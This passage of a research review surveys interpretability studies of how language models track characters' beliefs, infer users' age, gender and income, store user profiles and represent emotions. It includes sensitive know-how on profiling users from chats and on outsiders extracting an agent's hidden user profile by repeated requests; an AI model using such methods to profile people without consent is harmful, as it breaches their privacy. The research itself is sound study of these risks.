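The model also has to determine that Alice's belief is out of date, which requires using the fact that she drove away. The photograph case depends instead on when someone took the photo, and the list case on whether the program made a copy. Something earlier in the computation must therefore link people's beliefs to what they have seen. Sahin and colleagues could easily have missed this link because they replaced the heads' outputs only at the final token, after the model had read the whole story. The visibility lookback that Prakash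 and colleagues found begins earlier, in the sentence about who can see whom, and may be part of the link.

Other studies have found parts that look more specialized. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that designs and runs experiments on language models, and used it on Pythia-1B. Each test question described someone with a false belief, such as that the 2026 World Cup final was in Los Angeles and not New Jersey, and asked either what the person believed or what was true. Switching off a single attention head cut accuracy about the belief from 86% to 34%. Accuracy about the fact stayed at 71%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. This is good evidence that the model handles the two questions differently, but it does not show that the head is specific to minds. The head might respond just as strongly to other inaccurate representations,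 such as an outdated map. The questions also stated the belief outright, so the model did not have to infer it from what the person had seen.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* supports a position between the two. Its experiments gave three models with about 7 billion parameters statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The activations held the color in the same form whether it was Anna's belief or the truth, and transplanting that part of the activations changed answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna. A separate pattern, at the point where the question is asked, selected whether the model read out the belief or the truth, and the pattern for selecting the belief was almost unrelated to the one for selecting the truth. This suggests that the storage is general and the selection is specific to belief.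 However, the paper also reports a similar arrangement for fiction and hypothetical situations, so belief may be one of many contexts that the models handle this way.

Psychologists and neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about people. In 1990, Deborah Zaitchik found that preschool children had trouble with outdated photographs as well as false beliefs, which suggested a general difficulty rather than one specific to beliefs. In later brain imaging, the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, responded more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs. Many researchers take this as evidence of a dedicated system, but others have questioned whether the comparison measures theory of mind or working memory.

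Even if people have a dedicated system, it may not correspond to the divergence heads. A 2022 study by Branden Bio and colleagues found that activity in this brain region reflects what someone believes, but not whether the belief is true. The divergence heads instead indicate that a belief is outdated, without giving its content. People could also have a general detector of outdated information. A difference from the human brain would show that models lack theory of mind only if theory of mind, by definition, has to work as it does in people.

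If theory of mind means the ability to attribute beliefs and predict behaviour from them, the case for counting a general mechanism as theory of mind seems stronger. These studies don't establish how far the ability extends. A signal that a belief is out of date is enough for a story with one person and one change. If two people have different outdated beliefs, the model must also track which belief belongs to whom. Prakash and colleagues' labels could do that for two characters, but Sahin and colleagues have not tested whether the divergence heads can. They also have not tested beliefs that change several times, or beliefs about other people's beliefs.

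In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) studied negotiations over food, water and firewood instead of stories. They recorded the activations of small Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models reading a negotiation, put them into a second copy of the same model, and asked the copy what each party wanted, believed and intended. The copy did best with activations from early layers, but even then it was right about the parties' wants at most 41% of the time. Activations in the first few layers are still close to the words themselves, so the copy may have done the inferring. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the studies that found characters' beliefs in the middle layers. In one example from the paper, a model correctly inferred that the other party wanted firewood but then offered water. It made a suitable offer only when it was told to consider the other party's state of mind.

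## Reading the user from a model's activations

Researchers have also used probes and steering to look for facts about the user. Most of this work concerns lasting traits such as age, gender and income. Users seldom state these, but their messages often hint at them, and a chatbot that picked up the hints could adapt its answers to the user.

### Probes for age, gender, education and social class

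In the best-known study, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues examined Llama-2-Chat-13B, a Meta chatbot from 2023. They had few real conversations with users whose background they knew, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to play the users. Each simulated user had an assigned age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. The released data contain 2,900 to 4,500 conversations for each trait.

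Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to sort these conversations into four age groups, two genders, three levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. They left out a non-binary category because it was confused with sexual orientation in the generated conversations. One set, the reading probes, used the activations after an added prompt that asked the model about the user, and had an accuracy between 0.94 and 0.98. The control probes used the activations at the end of the user's message and scored slightly lower, between 0.91 and 0.96.

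Chen and colleagues also used the control probes to steer the chatbot. When they moved its activations along a direction from one of these probes, it gave a different answer to the same request. A follow-up paper, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), repeated this on several open models with 120 requests. Steering had the same effect on the answers as telling the model about the user in the prompt. As the researchers gradually raised the user's apparent socioeconomic status, the model suggested increasingly expensive items.

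### What the wording gives away

The probe accuracies look like strong evidence of a user model. In October 2026, Garg tested how much of that accuracy the words alone could explain. Garg trained a classifier on the same conversations, using only the frequencies of words, pairs of neighbouring words and short strings of letters.

| Trait | Chance | Wording only | Reading probe | Control probe | Normalized score of reading probe |
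|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

Every reading probe scored within the margin of error of the wording-only baseline, and every control probe scored below it. The baseline scored about as high when Garg used only the user's side of the conversation, so the hints were in what the imaginary users wrote. Some of those hints had little to do with the trait. A classifier trained on users played by GPT-3.5 and tested on users played by Llama-2-Chat scored only 0.76 for gender, 0.88 for age and 0.90 for socioeconomic status, evidently because it had learned some patterns specific to how GPT-3.5 plays, say, a woman.

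The last column of the table shows how much a probe adds to the wording. Garg calls the wording-only baseline the floor, and the best score that anyone could reach from the full text the ceiling. The normalized score is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A score of 0 means the probe did no better than the wording-only classifier, and a score of 1 means it captured everything that classifier missed. Nobody knows the true ceiling for these conversations, so Garg set it to 1, the highest possible accuracy. For gender, the formula gives (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25. The table shows 0.27 because Garg used unrounded figures.

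The gender probe's normalized score of about 0.25 is too imprecise to show that the probe recovered a quarter of the missing information. The gap between floor and ceiling is only 0.08, so a small change in either accuracy changes the score a lot. The 95% confidence interval for the gender floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94. The score would be about 0.45 with a floor of 0.89 and zero with a floor of 0.94. For education, the control probe was only four points below the floor but had a normalized score of −1.17.

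The normalized score works much better when the floor is low. Garg also reanalyzed probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. Other researchers had trained these probes on number comparisons and tested them on Spanish–English translations. The probes scored 0.97 and wording alone scored 0.49, which gives a normalized score of 0.94. That score hardly changes across the floor's confidence interval. For the user traits, Garg recommends comparing raw accuracies instead of normalized scores.

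Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model. The role-played conversations were written to reflect each trait, so almost any method would have detected the trait. To settle the question, researchers would need conversations whose wording does not hint at the trait.

Garg's reanalysis doesn't cover the steering results, which are better evidence because they show that changing Llama's activations can make it recommend more expensive hotels. This suggests that the activations include something like the user's budget, and that this can affect the model's advice, whereas a word count can only predict that a user is rich. However, the steering direction came from the same role-played conversations, so it may partly represent luxury vocabulary, and steering alone doesn't show that the model uses it in ordinary conversations.

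Chen and colleagues also tested their probes on Reddit comments by real people, where they matched the writers' self-reported gender 89.5% of the time. This makes it less likely that the probes had learned only the quirks of role-play. But the comments had no baseline that predicted gender from wording alone, so it isn't clear what the activations added.

### Training a decoder to describe the user

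A probe trained on users' real traits may also miss what the model has wrongly inferred. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the AI research organization Transluce therefore looked for the model's "revealed belief", or the assumptions about the user implicit in its answers.

The researchers looked for a revealed belief by asking the model a question whose answer depends on the trait. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driver's license and the model names an office in Tokyo, the answer implies that the user lives in Japan. The researchers collected several answers and used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge what each one implied about the user.

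The researchers then built training examples for two Meta models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Each example began with an instruction that revealed something about the user, such as that they exercise a few times a month, followed by a question, such as how many calories they should eat per day. The researchers kept an example only if the model's answer fitted the instruction, and fitted it more clearly than the answer the model gave without the instruction. They kept about 79,000 examples for the smaller model and 110,000 for the larger one.

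Choi and colleagues used these examples to train a decoder, a second copy of the same Llama model that answers questions about the first copy's activations. The decoder receives the activations in place of ordinary words, and a question in plain English, such as what nationality the first copy infers the user to be. A probe has to be trained separately for each trait, but the decoder can answer questions about traits that were missing from its training. The researchers tested this by holding back six traits, including gender, age group and religion.

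The decoder received only the activations from the user's question, not those from the instruction. The question "How many calories should I be eating per day?" doesn't indicate how often someone exercises, so the first model must have carried that information forward from the instruction. This is better evidence than the role-played conversations give, but because the instructions often stated the trait outright, it is evidence that the model retained a trait, not necessarily that it inferred one.

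Asking a model directly is a simpler way to find out what it has inferred. Direct questions often worked well, especially in multiple-choice form, but they were less reliable for gender. The researchers compared the two methods on PRISM, a collection of real conversations with users who had filled in a survey. With Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder gave the user's stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for direct questions. With Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder was right 47% of the time, an open question 26% and a multiple-choice question 6%. Guessing male or female at random would be right about half the time, so the decoder did no better than chance on the larger model. The direct questions scored far below chance, probably because the model often declined to answer.

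The decoder was better at identifying what the model's answers assumed. It matched Llama-3.1-8B's revealed belief about the user's gender in 73% of the PRISM conversations, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' real gender. The researchers could make this comparison for only one trait and one model, because their follow-up questions often influenced the result. For example, when they asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman.

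### Editing the activations through the decoder

Choi and colleagues next tested whether the model used the information the decoder had found. They adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a different answer, for example that the user was from Lebanon instead of Switzerland. They put the edited activations back into the model and looked at how it answered.

When the decoder read all the layers, the edits usually changed the model's answers to match the new trait. A decoder that read only one middle layer identified traits about as well, but the edits had much less effect on the model. The researchers could make this decoder output "male" while the model kept answering as if the user were a woman. A decoder can therefore identify a trait accurately from information that has little influence on the answer, at least in the form the edits changed. The decoder is also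 a language model, so it may have done some of the inferring itself.

In a separate experiment, the researchers edited the model without using the decoder. They traced which neurons, individual units within a layer, most influenced the country that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to a user, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They then strengthened one group while the model read messages that suggested a different country, such as one about eating kimchi stew every morning. When the model was asked to fill in a biography of the user, strengthening the France neurons made it more likely to name France as the user's country, and the decoder's answers changed along with the model's. The decoder had never seen edits of this kind in training, so this is good evidence that it was detecting something the model used. But the messages were deliberately stereotyped, with easy clues such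 as kimchi.

Almost all of these experiments used small or fairly old open models. Anthropic has applied a related method to its own models, including Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They rewarded descriptions that allowed an accurate reconstruction, so they didn't need to decide in advance which traits to look for. The descriptions still mentioned users' gender or occupation when the model could infer them from the text.

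In one case from this research, an early version of Opus 4.6 appeared to have a false model of the user. It sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English, and descriptions of its activations repeatedly included the idea that the user was probably a native Russian speaker. One message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed this to champagne. They eventually found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in another language.

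The descriptions helped find the fault, but they don't prove that the model replied in Russian because it represented the user as Russian. The faulty data could have taught it both to represent the user that way and to reply in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the descriptions often include invented details, such as a king the text never mentions, though the general theme is usually right. They place more trust in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

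### Learning from the model's own answers

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to find a compact user model in ordinary conversations. Like Choi and colleagues, they were interested in what the language model infers about the user, whether or not it is true. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

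They began with about 58,000 texts. About 27,000 were real conversations between people and chatbots, and the other 31,000 were prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules. They included these prompts because hostile or deceptive users are rare in normal conversations.

For each text, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 traits of the user, including gender, continent, income, trust in AI and apparent emotional state. They varied the wording and the order of the options, then averaged the probabilities the model gave to each answer. They used these averages as the labels, so they didn't need to know anything about the real users.

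They then used two copies of the model and left the weights of both unchanged. The first copy read the conversation, and the second saw only a question about the user. Between the two copies the researchers placed a narrow channel, consisting of two grids of numbers called *A* and *B*. *A* compresses the first copy's activations at the last token, a list *h* of 4,096 numbers, into a list of 128:

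v = A·h

*B* expands these 128 numbers, which the researchers call the user vector, and adds them to the activations *h′* of the second copy, which become h′ + B·v. Holmov and colleagues trained *A* and *B* to make the second copy's answers match the labels as closely as possible. Since the second copy was not given the conversation, all its information about the user had to come through the user vector.

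Compressing Llama's activations into user vectors lost little information. Probes on the user vectors predicted Llama's answers about the user with 77% accuracy, compared with 80% for probes on the full activations and 41% for probes on random vectors. A baseline that used only the wording would have been more informative than random vectors, since the words alone might predict many of the same answers.

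To steer the model, the researchers took the difference between the average user vectors for two answers, such as "male" and "female". They added this difference to the activations through *B* and counted how often the model's answer changed to the new value. For comparison, they also steered with the same kind of difference taken from the raw activations, and with random vectors of the same size.

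| Model | User vector | Raw activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector was the most effective in all three models, by a wide margin in Llama. When Holmov and colleagues replaced *B* with a random grid but kept the same user vector, steering weakened for 85 of the 86 pairs of answers they tested in Llama.

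There are two reasons to be cautious about the 78%. First, the researchers measured the flips with the same kind of multiple-choice questions they had used to train *A* and *B*, which gave their method an advantage over the raw activations. Second, when they steered Llama on one trait, its answers about the other 12 also flipped 37% of the time on average. Some of these flips are reasonable, because traits like income and education are related in real life. But at that rate, the user vector is closer to a general impression of a person than to a set of separate facts.

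Less evidence comes from outside the multiple-choice format. In a few examples, editing the user vector changed the main character of a story or the film the model recommended. Steering on the user's apparent intentions also affected how often Llama refused harmful requests.

### Stated traits and inferred traits

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on stated traits would work on natural conversations. They put a sentence about the user, such as "I don't have much money", in front of ordinary requests and trained probes to identify the trait. On similar examples, the probes for Llama scored 0.99 on a measure that gives each possible answer equal weight. On natural conversations they scored 0.43, where guessing would give about 0.34. Scores for the other two models' probes fell from 0.98 to about 0.40.

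Probes trained on the natural conversations scored 0.70 on those and 0.72 on the stated traits, so they transferred much better. Holmov and colleagues conclude that a model may represent a trait the user declares quite differently from one it infers. If so, many earlier studies that inserted a sentence about the user examined the wrong representation.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The researchers wrote only four sentences for each value of a trait and used the same four in the training and test examples. Only the requests that followed them were new. A probe could score 0.99 by learning to recognize the sentences, and a classifier that saw only the text would probably do as well. The labels also changed between the two tests, from what the user had said to what the model answered when asked. The drop to 0.43 is therefore a good reason not to rely on probes trained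 on artificial hints, but it is weaker evidence that the model has two kinds of user model.

Only about 20% of a typical user vector was specific to the user, and the rest was the same for everyone. From this shared part, the researchers' probes predicted a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leanings, a neutral mood and good intentions. The probes' confidence was high only for the good intentions. Holmov and colleagues think this default user probably reflects the conversations in their collection. Such a default would make many guesses correct without any information about the individual.

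The three models also represented users in partly similar ways. For conversations where two models disagreed about the user, the researchers converted the first model's user vectors into the second model's format. The second model's probes then gave the first model's answer about 54% of the time, compared with 30% after a random conversion.

### What a decisive test would need

None of these studies both tests a trait that the wording does not reveal and proves that the model uses its representation of that trait. In such a test, a reader must be able to infer the trait from the message as a whole, but no single word or phrase can point to it.

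Age would be a good candidate. Suppose that a user mentions in 2026 that she started school at five or finished university at 21, and that this was the year of the Sydney Olympics or the Rio Olympics. The four possible messages give these ages:

| | Sydney Olympics (2000) | Rio Olympics (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Started school at five | 31 | 15 |
| Finished university at 21 | 47 | 31 |

A researcher could then train a probe to tell users aged 31 from the rest. Each phrase appears in one message from a 31-year-old and one from somebody else, so a classifier that adds up the evidence from separate words can do no better than chance. Doing better requires combining the two facts with the date of the Olympics. A more flexible classifier could memorize the four combinations, so the full test would need many events and milestones, with some held out of training.

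The researcher should record the activations later in the conversation, when the user is asking for something else, such as a film to watch that evening. As with the question about calories, the user's words would not reveal the trait. If a simple probe could still pick out the 31-year-olds, and failed when the researcher shuffled the labels, the model would have inferred something about the user's age and retained it.

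The remaining question is whether the age affects which film the model recommends. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, have come closest to testing this. They gave five models pairs of conversations that matched except for a hint about the user's demographic group. A signal in a specific part of the activations tracked how much the recommendations changed, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the signal could suppress the hint's effect, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. The models still did almost as well on general tests. This suggests the models had relied on the signal. However, the hint was in the wording of the conversations. Whether the researchers could remove one trait's influence without disturbing others also depended heavily on the model and the trait.

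In the Olympics test, removing the representation of age should make the recommendations for a 47-year-old more like those for a user of unknown age. Replacing it with the representation from a 15-year-old's conversation should make the model suggest the films it suggests to a 15-year-old. As a stricter check, a direction calculated from the 31-year-olds who started school in 2000 should have the same effect on a conversation with one who finished university in 2016, because they are the same age even though the wording differs. Random vectors and directions for other traits should have much less effect, and the model's answers about the user's gender or income should stay the same.

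Success would be strong evidence of a user model, at least for age, but failure would be harder to interpret because a model doesn't have to work out a user's age before it needs it. The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found retrieve information from earlier in the text when a question requires it. A chatbot could similarly combine the two facts only when someone asks about retirement savings. That might help explain why the reading probes of 2024, which used activations recorded after a question about the user, did slightly better than the control probes. The researcher should therefore repeat the measurements with requests for which age matters a great deal.

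## How accurate models' guesses about real users are

The role-played users in Yida Chen and colleagues' study had traits that were easy to detect, because their whole task was to show them. Someone who uses a chatbot to fix spreadsheets may go months without revealing their age or income. Researchers also know a simulated user's traits because they assigned them, but they have to ask real users about theirs.

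### Guesses from a single conversation

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used two collections of conversations whose participants had described themselves in a survey. PRISM, which Choi and colleagues also used, has 8,011 conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They also used 26,521 English conversations from the Community Alignment Dataset, from 1,220 people in India and the United States, though about three-quarters of these began with a ready-made question.

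The researchers gave the PRISM conversations one at a time to Kimi K2.6, a large open Chinese model from 2026, and asked it to pick one option for each of seven traits. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses.

| Trait | Number of options | Kimi K2.6 | Same answer for everyone | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3 | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| English proficiency | 2 | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
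| Age | 3 | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 4 | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 4 | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |
| Ethnicity | 4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Education | 3 | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |

Gender and English proficiency were the only traits for which Kimi did better than giving every user the most common answer. For ethnicity, Kimi scored 68.4%, while that method would have scored 73.2%. Kimi guessed the common answers "male", "native speaker" and "18–34 years old" too often, and never guessed that anyone was 55 or older.

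Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained probes on two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They kept each participant's conversations in the same data split, so that no probe could score well by relying on patterns specific to someone in its training data. In the later layers, the probes usually beat both simple baselines, but not by much. Even when choosing between two groups of equal size, such as people under 25 and people over 54, the best probes scored around 0.7, where chance is 0.5. The probes on role-played users had scored at least 0.91, sometimes when choosing among four groups. English proficiency was the easiest trait to predict, perhaps because it affects how people write on any subject.

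These probes had no wording-only baseline, so it is unclear whether the models missed clues or the conversations contained few. One PRISM participant, for example, asked how to open a portal to another dimension, which reveals little about marital status. Yida Chen and colleagues' high accuracy on Reddit comments suggests that real writing can be more informative, so role-play is probably not the only reason for the gap. Kimi might also have done better with its reasoning mode on, or with more than one conversation per person.

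A study of advertisements suggests that the amount of data and the choice of model both affect accuracy. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash guess personal traits from descriptions of the ads that 891 Australian Facebook users had seen. It guessed gender correctly for 59% of single browsing sessions, and for 75% of users when it had their full history. For age, with seven brackets, accuracy rose from 20% to 41%. For income, with twelve brackets, it stayed between 9% and 10%, about the same as guessing one bracket every time. On a sample of 100 sessions, GPT-5 was right about gender 76% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and an average of 74% for six human judges. However, Facebook had selected the ads partly to suit each user, so they may reveal more about a person than an ordinary chat does.

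### When a topic stands in for a trait

A chatbot can treat groups of users differently without identifying who belongs to which group. Neplenbroek and colleagues showed this by adding questions, such as what starting salary to ask for in a new job, to the end of the real conversations. They compared the answers from Llama, Gemma and a Qwen model.

The largest significant gap between groups' average salary recommendations was $571, but recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations. The conversation's topic generally predicted the answers better than the users' traits or features of the language such as politeness and readability. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower salaries after conversations about budget travel or looking for work.

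Younger participants talked about job searches more often than older ones, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations. The model didn't need to represent their age to produce this difference. A researcher who saw only the difference between age groups could easily conclude that the model had guessed their ages.

Neplenbroek and colleagues compared pairs of users to separate the effect of topic from the effect of group. When both users had discussed the same topic, Gemma's recommendations differed by an average of $1,494 for users from the same group and $1,508 for users from different groups. When the topics differed, the averages were $1,678 and $1,681. Changing the topic therefore added about $180 to the difference, while changing the group added at most $14.

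However, adding topic to the researchers' statistical model typically reduced the influence of users' traits by only about 14%. The remaining influence could come from other habits of speech that vary between groups, or from real inference about the user. To find out which, researchers would need to intervene on the language model's activations, as Yan and colleagues did.

### Asking people about inferences from their own chats

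Commercial assistants can draw any conclusions about a user that a conversation seems to support, such as that someone is a Java developer or prefers bullet points. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), Llama-3.3-70B listed lasting attributes of this kind for 47 real chatbot users and 30 synthetic ones. Three paid annotators judged 1,983 of the attributes and found problems with an additional 22% of attributes when the conversations were real rather than synthetic.

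The researchers used GPT-5.4 to sort the doubtful cases. In 54% of them, Llama generalized too far, for example by concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. In 20%, the conversation the annotators saw did not support the claim. In 16%, Llama mistook the content of a task for a fact about the user. For example, one person asked for a fictional cover letter, and Llama recorded the applicant's five years in marketing as the user's own.

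Many of these mistakes were easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgements and sent the claims it flagged back to Llama for revision. In a test on 250 attributes, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%. But the annotators didn't know the users, so they could judge only whether a conversation supported a claim, not whether the claim was true. The person who asked for the translation, for example, may have been learning French.

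In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their chat histories to a tool that used a language model to extract facts and then draw conclusions from them. In the paper's illustration, a woman wants help with a sick-leave note but offers to finish a client handoff that night, and the tool concludes that she may feel pressure to work while ill. Each participant rated about twelve conclusions drawn from their own chats. Participants chose half of these as the ones that stood out to them, and the tool chose the other half from the remaining conclusions, picking those it scored as most sensitive.

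Participants rated 77% of the 215 conclusions as accurate and 7% as neither accurate nor inaccurate. Most were comfortable with most of what they saw, but 14 of the 18 objected to at least one conclusion. Some objected to errors like those Zhang and colleagues found. When one participant pasted in a job description, the tool took its details as facts about the participant. It also treated another participant's single request as a habit.

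People also objected to some accurate conclusions, including one about legal records related to a participant's gender identity and another that revealed unpublished research. Participants thought 23 of the 166 accurate conclusions were not useful for the system to know. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember family matters. Participants were least comfortable with conclusions that were both intrusive and surprising, rating their comfort at 1.7 out of 5 on average. They were less willing to let advertisers use the conclusions than to let the chatbot company use them.

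The 77% cannot be compared with Kimi's scores because Kimi had one conversation and had to answer every question, whereas the tool had a long history and could choose what to claim. People also tend to accept vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone, and many employed adults have felt pressure to work while ill. The study did not mix in conclusions from a stranger's history, which would have shown how much of the agreement was specific to the person. It is therefore good evidence about what people object to but weaker evidence of accuracy. It also tested the researchers' tool, not the assumptions ChatGPT makes while answering.

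### Profiles that outlast the conversation

A guess a model makes during a chat exists only in its activations unless the model writes it down, and the next chat starts without it. Many assistants also have a memory feature that saves information about the user and gives it to the model in later chats. The user may be able to read, correct or delete this information, which nobody can do with activations. But a saved mistake, such as the five years in marketing, can keep affecting answers long after the original chat.

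Stored profiles make it harder to tell whether an assistant has inferred something about a user. If it recommends a vegetarian restaurant, it may have inferred the user's diet from the current conversation or read the word "vegetarian" in the saved profile. A profile also doesn't guarantee a better answer. When Zhang and colleagues gave five models attributes that people had judged relevant, annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized replies as no better than generic ones.

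An outsider can sometimes work out what an assistant's hidden profile of its user contains. Li, Xiao and colleagues studied assistants that deal with other people on a user's behalf in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026). Suppose an outsider asks such an assistant to suggest a restaurant, without mentioning diet, and it suggests only vegetarian places. The user may be listed as vegetarian in the profile, but the choice could also be a coincidence. The outsider can repeat the request, then ask the assistant to arrange catering. Another vegetarian choice supports the guess, and a meat-heavy menu counts against it. If the request specifies a vegetarian menu, the choice is not evidence of what the profile contains.

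Li and colleagues tested their method on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using synthetic chat histories. For each service, they tested 20 facts that they had confirmed it had stored. Their score combines the share of claims that were correct with the share of facts recovered, and 1 is perfect. Their method averaged 0.500 and the next best 0.180, with at most three requests per fact.

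Predicting what an assistant will choose is easier than finding out why. On Amazon's service, another method predicted the choices almost as well, but its score for identifying the underlying facts was two and a half times lower. Someone might correctly predict that the assistant will choose a vegetarian caterer without knowing whether the profile mentions ethics, religion or a dislike of meat. Even correctly identifying the facts shows only what information the system has kept, not whether it is stored as a sentence or a list of numbers, or how the language model uses it.

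### Age and distress detection in ChatGPT

OpenAI already places users automatically in a version of ChatGPT with extra protections if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026). At launch, the signals used for age prediction included the account's age, usual times of activity, patterns of use and any stated age, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*. By October 2026, they also included the topics a user often discussed, and the system could overrule the birth date the user had given, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026).

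ChatGPT's age prediction system can mistake an adult for a teenager or a teenager for an adult, and OpenAI does not appear to have published how often either happens. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* explains that misclassified adults can regain full access with a selfie, so the selfie checks would reveal some of those errors. A 15-year-old treated as an adult has no similar reason to correct the mistake, so counting the teenagers the system misses would require a separate study of users whose ages are known. One test would not be enough, because predictions change over time, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

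A report of error rates would also need to give the share of users who are minors. If minors held 10% of accounts, and the system detected 90% of them but misclassified 5% of adults, it would flag 90 minors and 45 adults out of 1,000 accounts. A third of the flagged users would be adults, even though both error rates seem fairly low.

Accurate age predictions wouldn't show that the chatbot itself represents a user's age. The predictions use login times and account age, which are not normally part of the conversation, and the program that makes the predictions may be separate from the language model that writes the replies.

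The public evidence on distress detection is thinner. ChatGPT is supposed to alert parents when a teenager may be in serious danger. In October 2026, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Some of these conversations lasted an hour (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*).

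This is a serious failure of the alerts, because the testers stated the danger openly and real teenagers may only hint at it. But it doesn't give an error rate for real users. The testers were playing a part on accounts with little history, and the missing alerts don't show how often the system raises false alarms. ChatGPT may still have recognized the distress, because sending an alert requires both detecting a danger and deciding to tell a parent, and either step could have failed. The chatbot's replies to the testers would be better evidence of what it recognized, and a log of the detector's decisions would show which step failed.

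## How models represent the emotions of each speaker

Outsiders can only guess whether ChatGPT recognized the testers' distress, but researchers with access to a model's activations can look for such recognition directly. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published the most detailed study of this kind in April 2026. They examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025.

### Making a vector for each emotion

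The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each emotion, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it, 12 on each of 100 topics. They then ran the roughly 205,000 stories back through the model and recorded its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the character's emotion should be clear.

For each emotion *e*, they calculated

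v_e = h̄_e − h̄

where h̄_e is the average of the activations over the 1,200 stories about that emotion, and h̄ is the average over all the emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. To remove other patterns unrelated to emotion, the researchers ran the model on neutral text, found the directions that explained half of the variation there, and took them out of every vector. The result is an emotion vector. The further a token's activations point along the vector for "afraid", the higher its reading for fear. Most of the published readings come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

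The researchers first checked the vectors on a large collection of other documents, and the passages with the highest readings for each vector generally matched that vector's emotion. They also wrote twelve messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it. Messages about a loss, such as the death of a dog, raised the reading for "sad", and messages about good news raised "happy" and "proud". All twelve also raised "loving", even one from a user whose coworker had been promoted for work the user did. That user presumably didn't feel loving, so the reading probably reflects the sympathetic reply Claude was about to give.

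Another check varied only the number of milligrams in a message from a user who says they have taken Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the reading for "afraid" just before the reply went up and the reading for "calm" went down, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Emotional vocabulary alone can't explain these changes, since the rest of the message stayed the same.

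### Valence and arousal

The researchers also tested whether Claude arranges emotions as people do. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first direction ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For 45 of the 171 words, psychologists had collected people's ratings of valence and arousal. The words' positions along the first direction correlated at 0.81 with the valence ratings, and those along the second correlated at 0.66 with the arousal ratings.

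This did not surprise the Anthropic researchers, who expected a much simpler model of word meanings to give a similar arrangement. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, tested that expectation on a pretrained-only version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell had Claude write a new set of stories to the same design. In a sample of 300, none contained the name of its own emotion. Hollowell then made vectors from Gemma's activations in the same way. As a wording-only baseline, Hollowell made a second set by averaging the fixed numbers that Gemma assigns to each token before its first layer.

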